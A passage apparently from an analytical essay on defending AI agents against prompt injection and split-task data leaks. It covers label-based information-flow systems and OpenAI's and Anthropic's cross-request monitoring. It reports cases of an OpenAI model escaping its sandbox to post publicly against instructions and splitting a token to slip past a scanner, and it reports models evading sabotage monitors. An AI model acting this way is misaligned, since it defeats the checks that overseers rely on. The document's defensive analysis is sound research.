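The policy sorts files into datasets, one for each company, and groups the datasets of competing companies into a conflict class. Suppose Bank A and Bank B form one class, and an oil company belongs to another. A new analyst may open any file. Once she has opened one of Bank A's files, she can no longer open Bank B's, but Bank A's and the oil company's remain available. Let $H$ be the set of files she has read, $D(o)$ the dataset of a file $o$, and $K(o)$ its conflict class. She may read $o$ if

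$$D(o) = D(o') \ \text{ or } \ K(o) \neq K(o') \quad \text{for every } o' \in H.$$

She would have been allowed to read either bank's files first. What she may read next depends on what she has already read, and nobody has to decide whether she means any harm.

This rule alone leaves a gap. Suppose a colleague works for Bank B and the same oil company. If the first analyst copies Bank A's plans into the oil company's folder, the colleague can read them there without either of them opening a forbidden file. The salary leak takes much the same route through the workspace folder. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule for writing: nobody may write to one company's dataset while they can read another company's confidential data. The rule is harsh, since an analyst who has read files from both Bank A and the oil company can't write to either dataset. Brewer and Nash make an exception for "sanitised"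 data, disguised so that readers can't tell which company it concerns.

### FIDES: labels and a check before each tool call

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as the data moves. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft applied it to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Their system, FIDES, is a planner, which means it runs an agent's loop and decides whether to query the model, run a tool or answer the user.

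In FIDES, one part of a label lists who may read the data, and another records whether the data comes from a trusted source. When the agent combines two pieces of data, FIDES joins their labels. Only people who may read both pieces may read the result, so if $A$, $B$ and $C$ may read one document and $B$, $C$ and $D$ another, the readers of a summary of both are

$$\{A, B, C\} \cap \{B, C, D\} = \{B, C\}.$$

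Anything that mixes trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. In the basic version, labels affect the agent's actions as follows:

1. A tool returns data with a label, such as an email that only its sender and recipients may read.
2. The data enters the model's context, and the planner joins its label to the label of the context.
3. Whatever the model writes next, including a tool call, gets the label of the whole context, because the planner can't tell which parts influenced the output.
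4. Before the tool runs, a policy engine compares the labels with the firm's rules. A message may go out only if all its recipients may read everything in it. An action such as a payment may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it.
5. The tool's result, and anything the tool writes, gets the joined labels of everything that went into it.

The policy engine is an ordinary program, so a clever explanation can't persuade it to allow a call.

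A context that takes on the label of everything added to it soon becomes too restricted to be useful. FIDES therefore stores restrictive data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. If asked to forward three emails, the model can plan to read them and send "variable 1" without having their text in its context. If the plan depends on what the emails contain, a second model without tools can read them and return only a yes or no.

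### CaMeL: the plan and the data in separate models

CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates the plan from the data more strictly. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a "privileged" model writes a plan from the user's request, while a "quarantined" model reads untrusted data and has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against the rules before making it. Text planted in an invoice might change a value the quarantined model extracts, but it can't add a step to the plan.

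*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes CaMeL and FIDES as versions of Simon Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern, which keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context. FIDES can choose its next step after seeing a result, whereas CaMeL fixes its plan before the first tool runs. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some of the Python features that remain, such as error handling that changes the order of steps, make strong guarantees difficult. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

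The separation does not protect against a split task. The privileged model treats the user's request as trusted, so CaMeL carries out a malicious user's plan unless a rule about the data forbids it.

### The salary leak with labels

FIDES's lists of readers wouldn't stop the leak by themselves. The contractor is allowed to receive both the staff directory and salary figures without names, so he is on both lists and therefore on their intersection. The firm also needs a rule that covers the directory and the figures together.

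FIDES can accommodate one, because it requires only that labels can be joined consistently. The firm can label data by what it contains and join labels by taking their union. If $\ell(m)$ is the label of message $m$, the mail tool refuses to send $m$ outside the firm when

$$\{\text{names}, \text{salaries}\} \subseteq \ell(m).$$

Suppose three isolated sub-agents do the work. The first saves the directory, and the file gets the label "names". The second saves the salary list, which gets the label "salaries". The third attaches both files to a message without opening them. The message carries both labels, and the mail tool blocks it. The check uses only the labels and the address, so it works even though no sub-agent had the whole task in its context, and it would still work if the three belonged to different accounts.

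The check has to run outside the agent, where nothing the model reads can alter it. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents, and none met this condition even for file access. The agents controlled file access at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text.

A check on each message still allows the names to go out on Tuesday and the salaries on Thursday. The Chinese Wall closes this gap if the firm applies it to recipients, with names and salaries as two datasets in one conflict class. The mail system then keeps a record of what each outside recipient has already received:

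| Day | Message | Check on each message | Wall around each recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Names to the contractor | Allowed | Allowed |
| Wednesday | Salaries to an auditor | Allowed | Allowed |
| Thursday | Salaries to the contractor | Allowed | Blocked |

The wall also blocks legitimate mail. A contractor who received the staff directory last spring can't get anonymous salary figures for a new project. As a modest form of sanitising, the firm could replace the staff numbers with random ones before sending the figures, so that the two lists can't be matched by staff number. The wall also depends on the firm recognising the recipient. A contractor with a second address looks like a new person, and two contractors can compare their files, so the problem of unlinked accounts applies to recipients too.

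### Why labels have to outlast the session

If the workspace stores only the contents of the two files, the third sub-agent reads two unlabelled tables, and the mail tool has no labels to check. The workspace must therefore keep each file's labels after the session that created the file has ended.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) requires this persistence of any secure agent. In its example, an agent retrieves one user's private budget in a first session, stores it in memory, and reveals it to another user in a second session. The paper points out that data can cross such a boundary even when every tool call matches the user's request, which is also true of a split task.

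Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) note in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* that CaMeL tracks labels only through a single generated program, and FIDES only through a single task. So although Qu and colleagues credit CaMeL with fully enforcing the rules on data flow, by their definition its protection is complete only within one run.

Stanley and colleagues' system, GAAP, keeps a permanent log of which private data the agent has sent to which file or outside party. If one task writes a social security number to a file and another opens that file a week later, GAAP checks the log and labels the contents again. A wall around each recipient would need the history in this log. However, GAAP's permissions cover one data item and one recipient at a time. If the contractor has separate permissions to receive names and salaries, GAAP lets both through, so the firm would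 have to add a rule for the pair.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) found that defences failed where the record of an artifact's origin was missing, and *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that checking the wording later can't recover the missing record.

Keeping such a record is hard. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) presents a research assistant that logs every action and computes fingerprints for the files it handles. A fingerprint is a short code that changes when the file's contents change. The assistant doesn't compute fingerprints for files larger than 512 MB. When it delegates work to a specialist agent, it reconstructs the record afterwards instead of monitoring the work directly, so it may compute the fingerprint some time after the specialist wrote the file. An office agent with sub-agents would have the same gaps in its record.

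A record of how a file was made doesn't show that its claims are correct, either. For this reason, *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) recommends checking a file again whenever one session hands it to another.

The system also needs a way to remove labels, or a harmless report could never leave the firm. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agent memory, makes a trusted copy of an untrusted entry only after the system displays the exact text and a person or another verifier confirms it. The original entry stays unchanged. The firm could have a payroll manager release reports in the same way, but the protection would then depend on how carefully the manager reads them.

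### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and 36 planted instructions. The table shows results with GPT-4o. The attack counts leave out cases that the benchmark wrongly scored as successful, and the other columns give the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
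|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, the checks cut the basic agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%. FIDES reached 50%, so hiding data in variables recovered only about a fifth of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, which used the variables more skilfully, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16. Some of the failures are intended, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

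The zeros show only that the checks work when the labels are correct. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted. A firm that labels its own data without knowing the attacks in advance would make mistakes.

CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with its protections in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. It did much worse on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark in which the agent often has to adapt to what it finds along the way. Nearly all the defences that had been almost perfect on older benchmarks struggled there. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that CaMeL's attack success rate and task completion rate on AgentDyn were both zero for every model. The zero attack success rate is little evidence of security, because an agent that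 never finishes a task gives an attacker little to work with. Stanley and colleagues think CaMeL failed to complete tasks because its fixed plan can't respond to anything unexpected.

Stanley and colleagues found that CaMeL completed far fewer tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol than with the older GPT-5, so they used GPT-5 for their comparison.

GAAP allows the agent to revise its plan and carries the labels over to the new plan. On AgentDyn it performed about 10% worse than an unprotected agent. That figure assumes a user who approves every disclosure, so it doesn't reflect any work that a strict firm's rules would have blocked. In a separate test of 20 tasks with seven kinds of attack, GAAP blocked every attempt to extract private data. But it cost 2.9 times as much to run on the two public benchmarks, and took an average of 188 seconds per task instead of 28. It also asked the user 1.5 questions per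 task, even though it remembered earlier answers.

### Separate contexts for separate apps

Execution isolation controls which programs can exchange data. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives each app connected to an assistant its own model and memory. A central hub receives the user's request, chooses the apps and passes them the data they need. Apps can't contact each other directly. If the mail app needs a file from the cloud drive, the request and the reply go through the hub in a fixed format, and the user approves them. The hub also compares the app's request with its own plan and warns the user if the request looks unexpected.

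Wu and colleagues designed IsolateGPT to protect against malicious apps and malicious content. It can't stop an email from taking over the mail app, but it can keep that app from reaching the cloud drive unnoticed. IsolateGPT completed the same test requests as a version without isolation, and the added delay was under 30% for about three quarters of them.

In the salary leak, the user who approves the exchanges is also the one leaking the data, so they would click "allow" even if the personnel, workspace and mail apps each ran in perfect isolation. The hub would still be a good place for a label check, since everything that passes between apps goes through it.

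Commercial assistants may lack even this separation. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026), in *Confused ChatGPT*, found that third-party apps in ChatGPT share one context with the user and with each other, so text from one app can influence what the model does with another. They propose a separate context for each app. A mediator would summarise the relevant part of the conversation for the app, then inspect the app's answer before it enters the main context.

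They acknowledge that the mediator lowers the risk without giving a firm guarantee. An operating system can check a message between two programs by its type and permissions without interpreting the contents, but the mediator has to read free text to judge it, and that text may influence its decision. No fixed rule can separate a helpful remark about the user's preferences from an instruction disguised as one.

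Labels avoid part of this problem. A mail tool can prevent a forbidden transfer by checking whether an attachment is labeled "names" and "salaries". This doesn't require interpreting the contents, so the tool's decision is as predictable as the operating system's. However, the tool can't check whether the text it allows through is honest.

### Designed for a different attacker

Most of these systems are designed to defend against planted instructions, not a malicious user. FIDES assumes the user's messages are trustworthy. GAAP doesn't rely on the model or the prompt, but it protects the user's own data and lets the user decide who receives it.

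| System | Main threat | Whom it trusts | What the salary leak would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Planted instructions | The user and the agent's configuration | A rule about the pair, and labels that persist between tasks |
| CaMeL | Planted instructions | The user's request | The same |
| IsolateGPT | Malicious apps and content | The user who approves exchanges | A label check in the hub |
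| GAAP | Disclosure without permission | The user who grants permission | A rule about the pair, and permissions set by the firm |

So none of the attack figures measures how many split tasks these systems would stop. The rules about trusted sources don't help against a malicious user, but the rules about who may receive which data still work if someone other than the user sets them.

### What has to be named in advance

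The firm must list each forbidden combination before anyone tries it. With 20 kinds of data there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples. Most are harmless, so someone who knows the business has to pick out the ones to forbid. This takes so much work that AutoDojo left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests, because CaMeL would have needed extensive rules for each group of tasks.

A list can also miss another route to the same result. A table of salaries by department has no names in it, but if the legal department has one employee, everybody in the firm knows whose salary that is. The firm would need a rule about small groups as well.

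Some forbidden operations don't involve data that the defender could have labelled. The espionage campaign run through Claude Code targeted other organisations' computers, and Anthropic had no labels on their passwords and databases. An AI company can restrict its own tools, but it can't write data rules for every network its customers might reach.

### When labels spread too far

Labels accumulate. *APPA* (2026) describes an agent's context with a running label that each new document can only narrow. Once the agent has read something meant for internal readers, no later document restores its permission to send the context's contents outside. If each document has a 5% chance of carrying such a restriction, independently of the others, the chance that an agent has picked up at least one after $n$ documents is

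$$1 - 0.95^n,$$

which is about 79% for 30 documents. An agent that works all day would soon be unable to write to anyone outside the firm.

*AgentKernel* (2026) describes labelling a whole session as sound but unusable, because a single untrusted web page then restricts everything the session remembers. It instead labels each remembered item separately, and accepts that carefully written text could blur the boundaries between items and receive too weak a label. A separate list of permitted actions is a second line of defence.

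*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that labels can get lost when a model paraphrases or combines its inputs, but that restricting everything derived from labelled inputs could prevent much of the agent's useful work. Suppose a sub-agent reads both staff files and writes, "We employed three more people this year." The sentence reveals no salary, but under a rule that restricts everything derived from the files, it carries both files' labels and can't leave the firm.

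FIDES partly solves this, because its rules can consider how much information an answer can hold. The firm might allow a yes-or-no answer based on restricted files, since one such answer reveals very little. That is reasonable against a planted instruction, which may have only one chance to work. But a user who keeps asking can single out one salary among 1,024 possible values with ten yes-or-no answers. This is another split task, and the total leakage grows with the number of questions, as in Glukhov and colleagues' result. The firm would have to limit the total number of answers it releases about each file, counted across every account that can ask.

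### After the data leaves the system

Labels no longer apply to an answer once the user takes it out of the system. GAAP's log records only what the agent discloses, so it has no entry for a file that the user uploads by hand. GAAP still requires permission, however, before its agent passes on data from the service that now holds the file. FIDES normally checks tool calls and treats answers to the user as harmless. An employee could therefore ask for the names in the morning and the salaries in the afternoon, copy both from the screen, and send them from a private phone.

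The firm can treat the employee's screen as one more recipient and put a wall around each employee, which is close to what Brewer and Nash intended for analysts. Most staff would then see only one of the two lists. The payroll team needs both, so the firm has to trust its members or supervise them in some other way. Two employees who each see a different list could still combine what they know outside the system.

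## What OpenAI and Anthropic check beyond the single request

An AI company can't label all its customers' data the way a firm can label its own payroll files, but it receives every request to its models and can choose how many to examine together. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe checks on more than one request at a time. Most of the published results cover single requests and single conversations, and most come from the companies themselves.

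### The model OpenAI stopped using

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company paused internal use of a model known for disproving a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods, and it kept trying where earlier models gave up. In one case, OpenAI told it to post benchmark results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in, and made the submission.

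Another incident involved a split task but no malicious user. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked it for using an authentication token, which works much like a password. The model then divided the token so that it never reached the scanner in one piece. It wrote in its comments to the user and in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner, so anyone who read the whole session would have known.

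OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reads the full sequence of actions in a session, called the trajectory, and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit the user set. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let it continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It gives no numbers for catches or false alarms. One missed action, a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, did no damage only because it timed out, so the "low severity" rating partly reflects luck.

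OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is mildly reassuring, though any circumvention the monitor missed would not appear in its record.

### The version for customers

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. This means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a monitor like the internal one now covers customers' use of Astra. It reads the agent's reasoning, its actions and the conversation to check whether the agent is exceeding the user's request. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent without holding up each action, harm can occur before it intervenes.

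The monitor's ability to link requests depends on how a customer connects. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring of all tool-using work, but the card excludes one developer interface, Chat Completions. On another, the Responses API, some requests arrive without a lasting conversation identifier. The monitor still reads these requests, but it can't link them into a sequence or automatically pause the conversation, so the accumulation unit is a single request.

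OpenAI also doesn't say in its description whether the monitor combines an agent's record with those of its sub-agents. This matters for dots, the always-on agents OpenAI launched on Astra at the end of September, because they often delegate work.

This monitor probably wouldn't stop the salary leak, even if all three requests were in one conversation, because the user asked for everything the agent does. If the monitor did pause the work, ChatGPT or Codex might ask that same user to review it.

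Reading the whole record does seem to help against the threat this monitoring was built for. OpenAI ran sabotage tests on GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family. Monitors that could read its actions did much better than monitors that read only its reasoning, and a monitor that had the full trajectory and was tuned to the test environment caught nearly everything. The production monitor did less well and sometimes failed to assign the priority that pages the security team. Astra itself could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when instructed to try.

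Isolating contexts might also help prevent violations, and an OpenAI test of dots is relevant here. OpenAI gave them a first task, several related tasks and a final task in one persistent environment, and often changed what they were allowed to do along the way. With five tasks between the first and last, 8.6% of runs contained a moderate violation, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten, 19.7% of runs did. If each task carried the same independent risk, going from seven tasks to twelve would raise the rate from 8.6% only to about 14%. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, and it may be chance, but one possible reason is that the accumulated material from earlier tasks makes mistakes more likely. Separate contexts would keep some of that material away from the later tasks.

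### Malicious users: conversations and accounts

The Astra card's threat model includes split tasks. It describes a user who combines "individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into something harmful, and the card says OpenAI assesses risk at the level of operations and campaigns. The defences it describes work at several smaller levels.

A misuse monitor scans the messages in each conversation. A fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If so, a second model checks whether the answer belongs to a forbidden category, and can block it. In higher-risk cases, other classifiers examine the answering model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing) and hold the answer back until the second model has checked it. This can stop harmful content before it reaches the user. But a staff directory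 belongs to neither subject, so the first classifier probably won't flag it.

Account-level enforcement collects evidence over a longer period. Repeated attempts to chain exploits, for example, can count against an account. An account that crosses a risk threshold gets a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, a human one. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that the user apply for verified access, or ban it. These measures come after a pattern has formed, so they work better against an operation like GTG-1002, which Anthropic noticed because it went on for so long, than against one that takes three ordinary requests.

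The account isn't always the right unit to check either. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models may send thousands of people's requests through one account. Requests from unrelated people then accumulate in the same record unless the company attaches a safety identifier to each end user. These identifiers, which the card presents as optional, also let OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

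OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports better handling of "cross conversation context" and the use of monitors that read more context for high-risk users. The card also mentions "safety context", which combines warning signs from different conversations. OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence. Neither description gives the time span, the form in which OpenAI stores the signs, or whether they ever come from more than one account. OpenAI may well have tools that link accounts, but these documents don't describe any.

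OpenAI applies the wider view to users it already considers high-risk, but a user whose every request looks ordinary gives it little reason to classify them that way. OpenAI would already need the wider view to recognize that such a user is high-risk.

### Verified access

OpenAI also applies scoped authorisation at the level of the whole service, by checking who the user is. Through Trusted Access for Cyber, also called Daybreak access, organisations can apply for their teams and individuals can verify their identity. Individual members must also turn on stronger account security before they can use the main tier, Daybreak Blue.

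The difference for users is large. The table gives the share of requests Astra completed in OpenAI's own tests:

| Type of work | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red teaming | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests, even with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI presents this as evidence that the access stays within its intended scope.

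These figures show what verified users can do, but not how many of them would misuse it or how often someone is verified who shouldn't be. The card lists compromised accounts and use outside the approved scope as risks among trusted users. An attacker still can't get around the restriction by opening more ordinary accounts.

Anthropic makes a similar division. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two forms of one model. Fable, the generally available form, has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. For an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic limited access to vetted partners and used classifiers to watch for cyber misuse, according to *Section 3*, an outside summary of that model's card.

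### Anthropic's classifiers, summaries and clusters

Anthropic's exchange classifier reads an answer together with the conversation that led to it, but does not combine information across conversations. It needs the conversation because an answer can be a bare list of figures that can't be understood without knowing what the user asked for. It can also stop an answer partway through.

Anthropic has described hierarchical summarisation, a method for finding harm that appears only in bulk, which it developed when Claude began to operate computers. Click fraud, for example, consists of thousands of clicks on advertisements that are each harmless on their own. A model summarises each interaction, a model then summarises those summaries, and a reviewer reads the overview to decide which cases to open. The method works after the fact and depends on the first summaries. If one of them reads "exported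 a staff list", the reviewer has no reason to connect it with a salary file from another session.

Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, covers the widest unit of all, conversations from many accounts. It works in stages:

1. A model extracts features from each conversation, such as the topic and the task.
2. A program turns these into embeddings and clusters similar conversations.
3. A model writes a title and description for each cluster, leaving out private details.
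4. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

In Anthropic's best example, the company removed a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the pattern across accounts did, so checking each conversation separately would have missed it.

But those accounts were all doing nearly the same thing, which makes them easy to cluster. The salary leak's requests would again be lost among those from people with honest reasons. Clio also protects privacy by leaving out clusters with too few users or conversations. That limit would hide a split task carried out by one person in three sessions, unless investigators run the tool without it. When Anthropic introduced Clio, it said it didn't use the results for automatic enforcement, so a person has to act on them.

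### What the Claude tests cover

In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) summarises safety tests of its recent models. In one test, Claude receives 61 forbidden cyber requests, ten times each, while working as a coding agent. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 81.0%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused 85.2% and Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, refused 84.3%. The models were tested without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products.

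This is a test of single requests. It does suggest why a provider should remember refusals, though. If every request had the same 15.7% chance of getting past Haiku 5.5, and each try were independent, somebody who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.843^{10} \approx 0.82.$$

The real figure is probably lower, because a model tends to consistently refuse some requests and accept others. An average over 610 runs can't distinguish these two kinds of request.

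Other tests cover whole conversations or tasks. In an election test, a simulated user tried over several messages to get Haiku 5.5 to break the rules, and the model responded appropriately throughout 98–99% of the conversations. In another test, the model tried to carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job without alerting a monitor. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read their reasoning. With the reasoning hidden, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time on one test and Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time, partly because Haiku often declined to try. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, actions were more revealing than reasoning, so a monitor presumably works best when it can see both.

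The summaries for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 include no test in which a user splits a forbidden task across sessions. They cover only selected results from much longer system cards, so Anthropic may have run such tests.

### Who has measured what

| Measure | Accumulation unit | When it acts | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trajectory monitor, internal | One session | During the session | OpenAI's replay, without rates |
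| OpenAI's misalignment monitor, Astra | One conversation, or one request if there is no identifier | During the work, sometimes after harm | OpenAI's own tests |
| OpenAI's misuse monitor | One conversation | Before or during the answer | OpenAI's own tests, and jailbreak tests by outside firms |
| OpenAI's account enforcement | An account or an identified end user | After a pattern forms | None in the Astra card's section on safeguards |
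| Daybreak access | A verified person or organisation | Before access | OpenAI's tests of what Astra then completes |
| Anthropic's exchange classifier | One conversation | During the answer | Anthropic's trial on live traffic |
| Anthropic's summarised review | Many interactions | Afterwards | Anthropic's own account |
| Clio | Conversations from many accounts | Afterwards | Anthropic's own tests and examples |

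Outsiders tested parts of Astra's safeguards. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks and were told which stage had blocked their attempts, but found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that the protected model refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's section on safeguards reports no outside test of the account-level review and no catch rate for tasks split across accounts. The US government also tested Astra, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declined to elaborate when Fortune (2026) asked what the testing involved.

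### What users give up

A provider can connect requests only while it keeps records of them. If it deletes records after 30 days, it can't connect a request in March with one in May. Some OpenAI customers have a Zero Data Retention agreement, under which the company doesn't store their content, and OpenAI says its monitoring of Astra respects this. As a result, according to the card, OpenAI can't always explain to these customers in detail why it stopped a conversation. OpenAI doesn't say in the card's section on safeguards how much account-level evidence, if any, it keeps on them.

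A provider could store less than the full text of conversations. Isak and Dressman's system, for example, records which capabilities a user has obtained. This reveals less than the conversations would, but most people would still rather a provider not keep a permanent list of the sensitive things they have asked about.

Verification requires users to prove who they are. OpenAI also says it is taking steps to restrict access in high-risk jurisdictions, so a capable researcher may be shut out because of where they live.

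OpenAI warns that Astra's checks may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive security work, long-running jobs, and some work with no obvious connection to security. Through the API, a task stops if the misalignment monitor flags it. In SecureBio's biology test, Astra wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with about 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's users have had similar trouble. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that safety classifiers intervened in 5% of one benchmark with Claude Opus 5, down from 42%, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol never did. He approves of the change. Security professionals can apply for an exemption through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. He finds it baffling that Hugging Face, the AI company whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into, apparently hadn't applied and tried to respond with the ordinary version of Claude. He blames Hugging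 Face, but one could equally say that a company under attack is in a bad position to apply.

### Secrecy and error rates

OpenAI responds to these complaints that strict checks are a starting point, and it plans to widen Daybreak access and make the safeguards more precise. It concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" in a field where defenders and attackers use the same techniques. On secrecy, it says that the published version summarises an internal report whose details could help attackers.

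That is a good reason to hide thresholds and the exact signals that trigger a review, but a much weaker reason to hide error rates. Anthropic published the share of live traffic that its exchange classifiers flagged, and that number seems unlikely to have helped anyone get past them. A provider could likewise publish how many accounts its reviews escalate, how many of those turn out to be harmless, and how often outside testers complete a split task from one account and from several. Without such figures, customers can't judge whether the stored data and the interruptions give them much protection against this kind of misuse.
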